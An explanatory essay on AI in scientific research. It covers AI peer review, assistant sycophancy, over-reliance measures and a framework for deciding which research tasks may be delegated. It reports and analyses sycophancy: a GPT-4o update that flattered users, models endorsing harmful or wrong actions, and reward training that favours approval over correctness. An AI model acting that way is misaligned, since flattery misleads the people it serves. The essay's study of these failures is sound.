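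This does not mean that using AI makes research worse. Complex wording in an AI-assisted paper may be a sign that the authors let the AI write most of it instead of only correcting their grammar, and authors who take less care over the text may also take less care over the experiments. Either way, if half of the submissions an editor receives are AI-assisted, the two trends may cancel out, and she will then learn almost nothing about the research from the quality of the prose.

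She could ask an AI to review the growing number of papers, but AI judges are not yet dependable. Evans found that automated evaluators, including leading models, agreed only weakly with scientists about the quality of ideas. The AI Scientist's reviewer accepted about half of the papers that a conference had rejected. Training can help. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and agreed with the ratings about as well as human peer reviewers agree with each other. But the scientists in the survey favoured ideas that resembled their own. A model trained on their ratings may learn this preference, and a journal that used the model for every submission would apply the preference more uniformly than a changing group of human reviewers would.

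Using the same model to write papers and to review them is riskier still. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of papers contain a serious statistical mistake, such as counting repeated measurements of one flask as separate flasks. If reviewers miss a fifth of these mistakes, 2% of all papers pass review with a serious mistake. But a model that made the mistake while writing may not recognise it while reviewing, so its approval is not an independent check. If it misses four fifths, the figure rises to 8%. Authors can also show the model their drafts and revise until it approves, and its approval at the journal then gives the editor very little evidence that the paper is sound.

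AI could be more useful for narrower tasks. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that it could flag inconsistent methods and verify particular claims, and an editor could then confirm its findings. Eren and Perez want reviewers and editors to disclose which system they used and what they asked it. Eren and Perez would also forbid journals to let an AI make the final decision. A journal could also test its AI reviewer on papers with known mistakes, including some papers written by the same model, to see which mistakes it misses.

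Without a reliable way to judge the work itself, busy editors may rely on the authors' reputations and universities. Kusumegi and colleagues point out that this would undo some of the good AI has done. The biologist in Seoul could now write as fluently as anyone, but an editor who had stopped trusting fluent prose might choose a paper from a more famous laboratory instead.

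## How assistants are meant to behave: agreement, challenge and reliance

Scientists may discuss a paper for months with a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude before an editor sees it. They seldom tell the assistant what role to play, so whether it questions them, advises them or simply agrees depends largely on how its developer trained it.

Suppose a doctoral student dissolves a new compound in a solvent and adds it to three flasks of cells, leaving three others untreated. The treated cells grow more slowly, so she asks an assistant to interpret the data and mentions that the compound seems to block a growth signal. An agreeable assistant explains how such a block might work. A better one also points out that the untreated flasks contained no solvent, so the solvent alone could have slowed the treated cells.

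### How approval becomes agreement

A developer can make a model sycophantic without meaning to. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models. The company first trains a language model on examples of ideal replies. The model then answers prompts, and OpenAI rates the answers using several "reward signals", including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely.

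In a simplified version with two signals, the reward for an answer is

$$R = (1-w)\,C + w\,L$$

where $C$ is its score for correctness, $L$ is how much people like it, and $w$ is the weight on being liked. Say the answer that mentions the solvent scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for being liked, while the agreeable answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. The better answer wins as long as $w$ is below about 0.56. But raters who know no more about cells than the student may overlook the solvent and give both answers the same score for correctness. The agreeable answer then wins even if $w$ is tiny. Rewarding approval is therefore riskiest for claims that raters cannot check, as is often the case with new research. A formal proof is safer in this respect, because Lean can score its correctness.

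Raters also tend to prefer confident answers, correct or not, according to research reviewed in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025). A model trained on such ratings may learn to agree confidently with the student.

OpenAI wrote its account after an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted that it had not caught the problem before release.

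### A study of personal advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what their users had done or planned to do. In one example quoted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

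Cheng and colleagues tested AI models on 3,027 general requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal behaviour. The paper's headline figure, that AI endorses users "49% more often" than people do, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it understates the difference on general requests for advice, where the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

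However, the rates for general advice and harmful actions leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user did. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general questions counted toward the rate. The percentages may therefore understate how often the models avoided taking sides.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a critical model over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a seven-point scale after the sycophantic replies than after the critical ones.

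| Experiment | Participants | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, but one short conversation still changed how people judged their own behaviour. It is less clear how much of the change came from flattery, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition for comparison. They left it out because people often took neutral replies as approval. Criticism may have caused some of the gap between the two groups by making one less sure of itself.

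People who received sycophantic replies rated them 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the same source again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this stated intention, and the researchers did not check whether people came back. A developer who rewards highly rated replies in training would also be rewarding sycophancy.

Warnings may not help much. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as strongly. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their model more objective were more strongly affected.

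### Agreement about data

Unlike someone who asks about a quarrel, a scientist who asks about her data can run another experiment, and she knows that reviewers will look for mistakes. But she may have spent a year on her hypothesis and want it to be true. The experiments on personal advice therefore give some reason to worry about her, but they don't measure how large the effect would be for scientists.

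Cheng and colleagues note that earlier research mostly tested whether models agree with explicit false claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A forum post, *AI sycophancy (excessively agreeing with user) is pervasive and harmful*, mentions a preprint that measured sycophancy in competition mathematics. Such tests are easy to score because the right answer is known, but for the same reason they are little help in predicting how a model will respond to a student whose data allow two explanations.

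A more realistic test would give an assistant the same data twice and change only the user's opinion. In one version a student writes that the compound works, and in the other she suspects the solvent caused the result. An assistant that endorses both opinions is agreeing with her rather than assessing the data. The test should also include cases where the user is right. Human colleagues should be tested too, because they also flatter each other. No one seems to have published results from such a test on researchers' own data.

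### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Developers can also train a model to follow written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's "Model Spec". Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create training data and rank responses. An answer can then score well because it fits the principles, even if users would have preferred a more flattering one.

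In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude not to be sycophantic or to encourage reliance on itself that isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for her.

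Anthropic also wants Claude to foster "independent thinking over reliance on Claude". One reason is that Claude talks to so many people, and nudging them all towards its own views could affect society as a whole. When Claude disagrees with a user, it should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", but respect their right to decide.

OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026). The foundational value is "faithfulness to human intent", which means working out what people want instead of following their words literally. Another is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

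Objectivity is the default, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A user can explicitly ask for a particular slant, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what she would like to hear. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should also check with a user who might not endorse her own request on reflection.

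Both sets of principles imply that the assistant should tell the doctoral student about the solvent. Anthropic's rule against deception covers selective emphasis, so an answer that developed her explanation without mentioning the obvious alternative would probably break it. That answer would also not be objective by OpenAI's standard. She could still ask either assistant to make the best case for her hypothesis, as practice for a debate, because she would know the answer was one-sided.

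It is harder to say whether the assistant should interpret the data for her at all. If she has told Claude that she wants to get better at analysis, Anthropic's principles suggest that Claude should ask for her interpretation first. If she has written only "interpret these data", Claude must judge from the context whether she would later be glad that it did the work. She is a doctoral student, which suggests she wants to learn, but she may already know how to analyse such data and be short of time.

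OpenAI's approach would let the model use what the student has said before, as long as it shows its assumptions. In an example that Infobae reports, the model helps someone compare job offers and takes into account that they once said they wanted predictable hours, but lets them correct this. The model could similarly tell the student that it gave a full interpretation because her draft is due on Friday, and offer to let her try first next time.

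Thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. The difference affects how easily outsiders can check a model's conduct. They can test whether a model adds a slant nobody requested, but to test whether Claude correctly inferred what a student would endorse on reflection, they would have to ask the student, perhaps years later. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to identify, but it generally prefers to cultivate judgement because rules cannot cover every situation.

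### Do the models behave this way?

Anthropic wrote in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals. OpenAI made a similar admission about its updated principles, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

An assistant can behave very differently from how its developer says it should. In February 2025 OpenAI added to its Model Spec that its models should act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic*. About two months later, OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

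Newer models seem to be better. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gives over two thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier models. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, one of the models in the *Science* study, so the study's percentages may be too high for today's assistants. But the improvements mostly concern people in distress. A model may learn to recognise a delusion and still accept a plausible mistake about a solvent, because nothing about the mistake is alarming.

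### How to measure over-reliance

Even an honest assistant can lead people to rely on it too much. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a behavior, separate from the trust people feel. A student who distrusts an assistant may still copy its answer because she is in a hurry, so asking her how much she trusts it would not reveal that she relies on it.

In the usual experiment, people give an answer, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Researchers can count how often they switch to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, they can use the "weight of advice":

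$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

If the student first thinks the compound adds 4 hours to the cells' doubling time, the assistant suggests 12, and she settles on 10, the weight is $(10-4)/(12-4) = 0.75$. This measures how far she moved, but experimenters also need to know the true figure to judge whether she should have. If it is 12, she was right to move and could have gone further, but if it is 5, her first estimate was closer.

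Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these methods work poorly for conversations with a language model. The student may ask twenty questions without giving a first answer, or she may reject the assistant's estimate but adopt its assumption that the compound is responsible. The researchers suggest tracking the assistant's influence from one turn to the next, measuring how much a draft changes, recording whether people open the sources, and planting errors to see whether people rely on the assistant less when it is wrong. Each method can mislead if used alone. For example, replacing "is associated with" with "causes" hardly changes the length of a draft but may be the assistant's most important contribution.

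They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a user over-relies if she uses the AI and does not achieve what she wanted. This is useful for tasks without a single right answer, but in research it can miss over-reliance. If the student's examiners overlook the solvent, she achieves her goal and her reliance counts as a success, although her conclusion may be false and she has not learned to spot the problem. To judge her reliance fairly, researchers would have to check later whether the result held up and what she can do without the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this longer-term "overdependence", in which someone habitually substitutes AI for her own judgement, from accepting a particular wrong answer.

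They concede that there is little evidence of widespread harm so far, and attribute this partly to the lack of suitable ways to measure it. That is plausible, but a problem missed through poor measurement could be small or large. They also expect measurement to matter more as AI improves, because the remaining errors will be harder for users to detect.

### Asking the assistant instead of a colleague

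Most of these measures track one person's use of one assistant, so they would not show whether that person had stopped talking to other people. In *Who Do You Trust More*, Hong and Drew (2026), two neuroscientists in South Korea, fear that researchers will turn to AI instead of their colleagues. An assistant answers at any hour, has no rival project and never makes a student feel stupid, while a colleague may take a week to reply and then criticise the whole experiment. Hong and Drew think that early-career researchers may reasonably prefer the assistant, but that science would then lose the arguments and mentoring it depends on.

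They offer no data on whether this is happening, and one result from Cheng and colleagues counts against a simple version of the worry. People rated a reply more highly, and were more willing to return to its source, when they believed a human had written it than when they thought the same reply came from an AI. People do not seem to prefer machines as such. But that comparison used identical replies, while the student is choosing between an immediate, friendly answer from an assistant and a colleague's answer that may be late and unpleasant.

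The colleague's answer can be worth the wait. He may remember that the same solvent ruined an experiment two years ago, a failure nobody wrote down. He also learns from the conversation and may check his own untreated flasks. If she asks only the assistant, she may solve her problem without anyone else in the laboratory hearing about it.

An assistant can also make such conversations easier. A student who is embarrassed to ask what a solvent control is can ask the assistant first, then talk to her supervisor about whether her experiment needs one. Hong and Drew want developers to test whether their models set boundaries that prevent unhealthy dependence. One modest test would be whether an assistant suggests asking a colleague when the answer depends on local knowledge it lacks.

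### Who should set the default?

People who need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one. The student doesn't know that she has overlooked the solvent, and if she is like the participants in the *Science* study, she may regard an agreeable answer as objective. This is a good reason for assistants to challenge users by default, and a stronger one if thousands of students share one assistant and its blind spots.

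But an assistant that objects too readily becomes uninformative. Suppose 30% of analyses are flawed, and an assistant objects to 80% of the flawed ones and 60% of the sound ones. After an objection, the chance that an analysis is flawed is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.36$$

This is barely higher than the 30% she started with, so a busy researcher would soon learn to ignore the objections. If the assistant objected to only 10% of the sound analyses, the figure would be about 77%, and she would have good reason to check. Developers should therefore reward assistants for the accuracy of their objections rather than the number.

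The case for deferring to users is that they know more about their own circumstances than the assistant does. An experienced biologist may have already tested the solvent and left the results out of the file. She wants a graph without a lesson, just as she might want a statistician to do a calculation without teaching her the method. It would be patronising for a company to decide which skills she ought to practise. Anthropic shares this concern and asks Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them.

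This argument is convincing when applied to lessons but much weaker when applied to facts. The assistant can make the graph and mention the solvent in one sentence. Reading it takes the experienced biologist a few seconds, but a student who never sees it may lose months. An assistant can therefore respect a user's choice about what help she wants without deferring to her about what the data show.

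The user could make the remaining choice, between an answer and a lesson. But she may be choosing late at night with a deadline the next morning, when she will nearly always want the answer. She could instead choose at the start of her doctorate, for example by telling the assistant to ask for her interpretation before giving its own whenever she uploads data. She could still override this instruction later, but she would have to do so deliberately.

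Letting each user choose could still leave a field short of people who can interpret data unaided. But one conversation with a student doesn't show whether there is a shortage, and it would be unfair to refuse her an answer because of a shortage she didn't cause. Her department is better placed to decide. Anthropic allows organisations that build on Claude to change its default behaviour and limit which settings users can change, so a university could provide an assistant that prompts students to try first and answers staff directly.

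A student who dislikes this can open another chatbot on her phone, which gives developers a reason to make theirs more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct sycophancy and suggest that regulators require tests for it before a model is released. Such tests could discourage developers from competing through flattery. But the student could still get an honest, correct interpretation elsewhere, so her department would have to keep asking her to explain the data in person.

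## A test for what may be delegated: Heidari and Mohseni's framework and existing rules

When a department makes a student explain her data in person, it finds out what she understands, whatever tools she used. Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, want science as a whole to protect this kind of understanding. Their October 2026 framework gives researchers a test to decide which tasks they may delegate to an AI.

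### Why people should still do science

Heidari and Mohseni begin with an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, and they think people should use the vaccine. But nobody could say why it works, and if the oracle disappeared, nobody could carry on its work.

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort. This makes their case harder to argue, but it also means that building a better model cannot refute it. Anyone who wants to keep people in charge only because today's agents write bad papers will have to reconsider when agents write good ones. The assumption covers AI's capabilities but not whether it shares human values.

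They argue that even in such a world, science would have an indispensable aim, which they call "durable collective human understanding". They mean a community's shared grasp of how and why the world works. No single person has to understand all of it, just as no single physicist on Hardwig's team understood all of the team's work, but people must hold it between them and teach it to the next generation.

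Heidari and Mohseni think such understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets people notice and correct failures, including those of AI. A society needs it to govern itself, because people cannot contest what they do not understand.

Heidari and Mohseni's point about failures seems to conflict with their assumption that AI is more accurate than people, who would presumably add little by checking it. They reply that an AI may be accurate in familiar fields but fail in a new one, or may pursue aims that people do not share. Nobody can rule this out by relying only on those AI systems. They accept that this reason would be weaker if people could show independently that AI was reliable and shared their aims. Their case would then depend on the value of understanding in itself and on self-government.

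### Two conditions for delegating a task

A researcher may delegate a task to an AI if the result meets two conditions:

- *Human understanding*: the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so in future.
- *Human direction*: accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

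Direction belongs partly to the public and its institutions, which set the goals and uses of research, and partly to researchers, who judge hypotheses, methods and interpretations. Heidari and Mohseni would not delegate direction even to an AI that knew perfectly what people value. They compare this to an election. If a computer could predict the winner with certainty, citizens would still have to vote, because the winner's authority comes from the vote. They welcome AI that proposes research priorities, as long as people set the standards for judging its proposals and can reject them. But they concede that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so science falls short of this ideal even without AI.

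Heidari and Mohseni apply the two conditions to each phase of research with an extended version of CRediT, a standard list of roles that many publishers use to record who did what in a study.

| Phase | What AI may do | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | Choose, give reasons, and read the work the study rests on |
| Choosing a method | Propose methods and criticise the researcher's choice | Understand a method before adopting it |
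| Carrying out the study | Take over steps that contribute little to understanding | Keep the steps that produce understanding |
| Checking results | Repeat analyses, find and fix errors | Understand any correction that affects the results |
| Interpreting | Offer alternative readings | Make and answer for the final judgement |
| Writing | Polish and elaborate an argument, give feedback | Work out the argument and defend every claim |
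| Peer review and replication | Check statistics, code and references; replicate studies | Evaluate the central argument, under a name the editor knows |
| Supervision | Help students with tasks they can already do | Teach, and have beginners practise core skills without AI |

Each field can adapt these defaults by going back to the two conditions. Heidari and Mohseni also suggest that papers separate "core references", which their authors have read and understood, from "skimmed references", which the authors have only consulted.

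### One study, two tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to know why doctors prescribe antibiotics that their patients don't need. She plans to review earlier studies and interview 40 doctors. Her search returns 6,000 abstracts, and she has an AI discard the irrelevant ones, which leaves 300.

This task passes. She wrote the criteria herself, including what counts as an unnecessary prescription, and she has screened abstracts by hand. A colleague who doubts the selection can apply the same criteria. Heidari and Mohseni think that in a review of a well-structured literature, understanding comes mainly from synthesizing the papers rather than finding them.

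She still has to check the AI's work. If she reads 200 of the 5,700 discarded abstracts at random and finds nothing relevant, she can be 95% confident that the AI wrongly discarded no more than about 1.5% of them. But that could be 85 studies, a lot to miss in a review of 300. If she read 1,000 and still found nothing, the maximum would fall to about 17 studies.

After the interviews, she gives the AI her transcripts and asks what they mean. It concludes that doctors prescribe mainly because they fear complaints, and she puts this in her paper. Suppose the AI is right, but someone at a conference asks whether the doctors are simply short of time, since a prescription ends an appointment quickly. She can't answer without asking the AI, because she has never compared the two explanations.

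Delegating the interpretation fails the understanding condition, even though the conclusion is true, because the researcher is repeating testimony she cannot defend. She could fix this by reading the transcripts and writing her own interpretation before asking the AI for others. The AI could then check that every quotation in her paper matches a transcript, a use that Heidari and Mohseni explicitly allow.

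They would instead advise a doctoral student doing her first review to screen the abstracts herself until she can do it competently. The experiments on programmers and pupils suggest that she may otherwise not learn how. The AI is equally accurate for both women, so a list of permitted tools would treat their cases the same way.

However, the understanding condition is about the community, which could still understand the interviews even if the researcher doesn't, because any specialist could ask to see the transcripts. One person's shortcut hardly ever deprives a whole field of an ability, so the condition would forbid very little if people applied it to single acts. It works better if people apply it to a practice and consider whether the field could still contest its claims if everyone interpreted interviews this way. Requiring a named author to answer for each conclusion has a similar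 effect, because that requirement applies to every researcher separately.

### Verified and understood findings

AI may also produce correct results faster than people can understand them. Heidari and Mohseni therefore distinguish a *verified finding*, whose correctness someone has checked by methods the community accepts, from an *understood finding*, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They propose four rules for managing the gap between the two.

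| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Labelling | Authors say whether anybody can explain each result that an AI found |
| Dependence | Authors point out where their argument depends on something that nobody understands |
| Building understanding | Funders pay for work that explains such findings, and institutions give credit for it |
| Priority | This work starts with findings that would be costly if wrong, that many others depend on, or that affect decisions about what matters |

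The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would carry the label "verified", and mathematicians who used it would mention that nobody yet fully understands why the theorem is true. Rubinstein's and Holtz's explanations would count as research in their own right and take priority over work on most of OpenAI's October manuscripts, because hundreds of results depend on the hypothesis.

The labels are rather crude. A finding can count as verified because the researchers reran their own analysis or because Lean checked every step of a proof, which are very different grounds for confidence. Heidari and Mohseni describe understanding as a matter of degree, but their label allows only yes or no. Holtz's readers, for example, can explain why the hypothesis follows from her inequality but not why the inequality holds. A sentence stating which check was done and which steps nobody can explain would be more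 useful than either label.

The dependence rule could also produce too many warnings. Suppose people don't understand 5% of the findings in a field, and each new paper relies on ten findings picked at random. Then $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of new papers would need warnings, and readers might stop noticing them. Authors could avoid this by mentioning only the findings their main conclusion depends on.

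Heidari and Mohseni allow an exception for emergencies in which the research itself must skip the work of understanding. For example, researchers might leave both the experiments and their interpretation to AI because a quick result would save many lives. Using a finding before understanding it doesn't require the exception, since the four rules already permit that. For the exception to apply, the stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose the decision, and explaining the results must take priority afterwards.

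A democratic decision may take longer than an epidemic allows, so a parliament would probably have to define in advance which emergencies qualify. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework. Heidari and Mohseni say that human direction still applies, and they count interpretation among the judgements that researchers should direct. In an emergency, however, people could in practice control the goal and the use of the answer, but not how the AI reached it.

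### Slower cures

If AI-run research could cure a disease years sooner, people may die because a rule slows it down. Heidari and Mohseni's best reply is that their framework does not stop anyone from using a treatment. Doctors can prescribe a drug that has passed clinical trials even if nobody fully understands how it works, as they still do with lithium. Heidari and Mohseni add that using what nobody understands carries its own risk, because people are less able to foresee and correct its consequences. In the extreme, they argue, humanity's survival requires people who can repair or replace the systems it depends on.

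These replies apply more to patients who need an existing drug than to those waiting for one not yet discovered. Suppose a funder can pay for ten AI-run drug searches a year, and one search in ten succeeds. If it instead spends a fifth of the money on explaining drugs that already work, it will find, on average, one fewer drug every five years. Heidari and Mohseni admit that such a loss remains and argue that the value of understanding justifies it.

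Whether explaining how a drug works would save more lives than searching for another drug depends on the drug. The explanation could save more if bacteria could become resistant to the drug or if it might harm a foetus. For a safe cream that treats a mild rash, the explanation is valuable mainly for its own sake, which is a poor justification to give someone dying for lack of a drug the search would have found. The priority rule helps because it directs money first to findings whose failure would do serious harm. A funder who took the objection seriously could follow that rule and leave the cream unexplained.

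### Could AI join the scientific community?

An AI that proposes, explains and criticises scientific claims does much of what scientists do. If it counted as a member of the scientific community, the community might already understand whatever the AI understands. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* opposes even calling such systems "scientists". It argues that they cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. The human authors have to answer for the work, oversee these systems and disclose what the systems contributed.

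Heidari and Mohseni agree that today's AI systems cannot answer for their claims, but their argument does not depend on this. They point out that communities decide whom to admit and whom to hold responsible, and that these decisions have changed before. If an AI could one day answer for its claims as scientists do, they think it would be hard to refuse it membership, and people would have to decide how to share the direction of research with it. Its understanding would still not be human, so it would not serve the aim they defend.

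Heidari and Mohseni's argument can seem circular because they include the word "human" in their definition of the aim of science. They defend this by claiming that science serves human ends, and that a society can pursue its own ends only if its members understand what they are doing. A reader who thinks understanding is equally valuable in any mind can reject the idea that only human understanding is good in itself, but must still explain how people could govern themselves if only machines understood the choices to be made.

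An AI can add to human understanding without being a member of the research community. If Claude taught number theorists why its long chains of theta lifts work, and they could then defend and extend the argument themselves, the community would have gained the understanding that Heidari and Mohseni want it to have.

### What existing rules ask for

Most current rules are about disclosure, responsibility and confidentiality. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in their fourth edition, are non-binding and presented as applications of existing standards. They recommend that researchers consider whether AI is the right tool, remain accountable, protect confidential material and disclose their use of AI. None of these four principles requires researchers to be able to explain their results.

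The European Commission announced this edition on 16 October 2026 as the most comprehensive update so far, with new guidance on AI agents, peer review and the evaluation of funding proposals. Under the previous edition, completed in May, AI cannot be an author and researchers should disclose "substantial" uses. Interpreting data can count as substantial, but basic editing does not. The researcher who studied prescribing could read the AI's interpretation critically, disclose it and accept responsibility for it, and still be unable to defend it when asked about short appointments.

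Journals have similar rules. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, an editorial by Jackson, Williams and colleagues (November 2026), explains those of two medical journals, the *JCI* and *JCI Insight*. Every published paper must state which AI tools the authors used and for which tasks. Authors are not penalized for using AI, but they must verify that its output is accurate. *When disclosure rules are not enough* reviews research that found that computer-science conferences differ in how strict they are and in what they ask authors to disclose.

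Rules for reviewers go further. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research, forbids reviewers to use AI to summarise proposals, assess their merit or draft evaluations. Reviewers may use it to improve the language of a report or search for general information, as long as they share nothing from the proposal. Recommendations from Ukraine's digital ministry also rule out delegating peer review to AI, and UA.News' *Ukraine has developed guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in science* reports that the recommendations bar algorithms from deciding on funding or qualifications. These rules come close to the direction condition because they require a person to make the judgement.

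The *JCI* bars reviewers from using AI, whereas Heidari and Mohseni would let them use it openly to check statistics and references. Jackson and colleagues worry that an AI company could train a model on a confidential manuscript. They add that even a private system might carry the manuscript's ideas into the reviewer's later work, and that the journal cannot verify which system a reviewer used. A journal could avoid much of this risk by running the statistical checks on a system it controls and sending reviewers the results.

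Some rules do address understanding, such as the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which Heidari and Mohseni describe as basing its norms on the value of understanding. The bioethicist David Resnik, one of the three who proposed the "AI guarantor", would go further than Heidari and Mohseni. Prothom Alo's *এআইয়ের সহায়তায় লেখা গবেষণাপত্রের মালিক কে*, which draws on a report in *Science*, quotes him as saying that people cannot morally take responsibility for something they do not understand. He thinks journals should not publish a paper if no human understands the AI's work. OpenAI had listed an AI as the sole author of its October manuscripts, and several mathematicians said they could not understand many of the proofs.

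Resnik's rule would have kept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis out of journals until somebody could explain it. But mathematicians could begin to explain it only because Alpöge had released it, so labelling such results is better than withholding them. Another bioethicist, Brian Earp, suggests that at least one human could verify the final result as a "certifying author". For a formal proof, that person could honestly vouch for the statement and the computer check without claiming to understand the argument.

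### Can anyone enforce this?

Even the existing disclosure rules have had little visible effect. *When disclosure rules are not enough* cites a study by He and Bu, who found that about 70% of the journals they analysed had AI policies, but only about 0.1% of the papers they examined from 2023 onwards disclosed using AI. The disclosure rate rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but other signs suggested that far more authors were using AI.

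Authors may prefer not to disclose that they delegated work to a language model if they expect to lose trust by doing so. The same article describes an experiment with 402 members of the American public, who trusted a researcher less if she had delegated part of the work to a language model than if she had delegated it to a doctoral student. Participants did not know whether she had checked the work, and other scientists might react differently.

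Editors also struggle to catch rule-breaking. In early 2023, the online publication E-International Relations told authors that their thoughts and words must be their own. Its editor-in-chief recalls in *Reflections on Generative AI in Academic Writing* that the editors soon saw texts that were clearly partly AI-generated, but they could not prove that the authors had gone beyond the permitted uses. They published some of these texts because the insights seemed worthwhile.

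Heidari and Mohseni expect this problem to get worse as AI improves, because nobody can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis herself or formed an interpretation before she asked the AI. They therefore want institutions to test what people can do. A doctoral programme can have students defend their methods aloud, analyse data in front of examiners and criticise an unfamiliar paper. Such tests can expose a false claim to understand a result, but probably not a false account of how someone used AI.

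This is a sensible change, but some of the tests they name are weaker than others. Replies to reviewers are one of the weaker tests, because authors usually write them at home and could leave them to an AI. Talks and oral examinations are harder to fake, but they take more of other people's time. A journal that published 1,000 papers a year could choose 50 at random and question each paper's authors for half an hour. That would take only 25 hours, plus preparation, and every author would know they might be questioned.

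Such interviews could also be unfair to people who are nervous or working in a second language. *When disclosure rules are not enough* likewise recommends live questions about evidence, assumptions and methods, but warns that nobody has tested whether they assess understanding fairly or effectively, and that one conversation should not decide the matter.

Researchers are also unlikely to protect their understanding if doing so harms their careers. Heidari and Mohseni want universities to judge researchers by a few works that the researchers select, and to reward them for what their students go on to do. Journals would limit how many papers an author can submit, so that human reviewers can keep up. Funders would ask applicants for an AI-use plan that explains how the team will maintain its understanding of the work. If only one university adopted these rules, it might lose staff to competitors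 that still counted papers. Funders are better placed to begin because they can set the same conditions for many universities at once.

None of this binds AI companies. Heidari and Mohseni say a company supports understanding when it releases results openly with proofs a computer can check, and impedes it when it releases results faster than the community can examine them. OpenAI did both in October. Scientific institutions have some influence through what they fund, but Heidari and Mohseni accept that their recommendations would not be enough without the companies.

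Heidari and Mohseni's own paper includes a detailed disclosure of how AI was used, but the disclosure, which Claude drafted, cannot show that they are able to defend every claim in the paper. Heidari reports that she wrote the thesis, the outline, the recommendations for each phase and the first draft without AI. Claude then identified four of the main objections, drafted some later revisions and suggested the wording of the two-part test, which she adopted with minor changes. This is consistent with their advice to work out an argument before asking an AI to elaborate on it. Heidari also presented the paper at a departmental lunch, which was better evidence that she could defend it, because her colleagues could ask questions, and she revised the paper in response.
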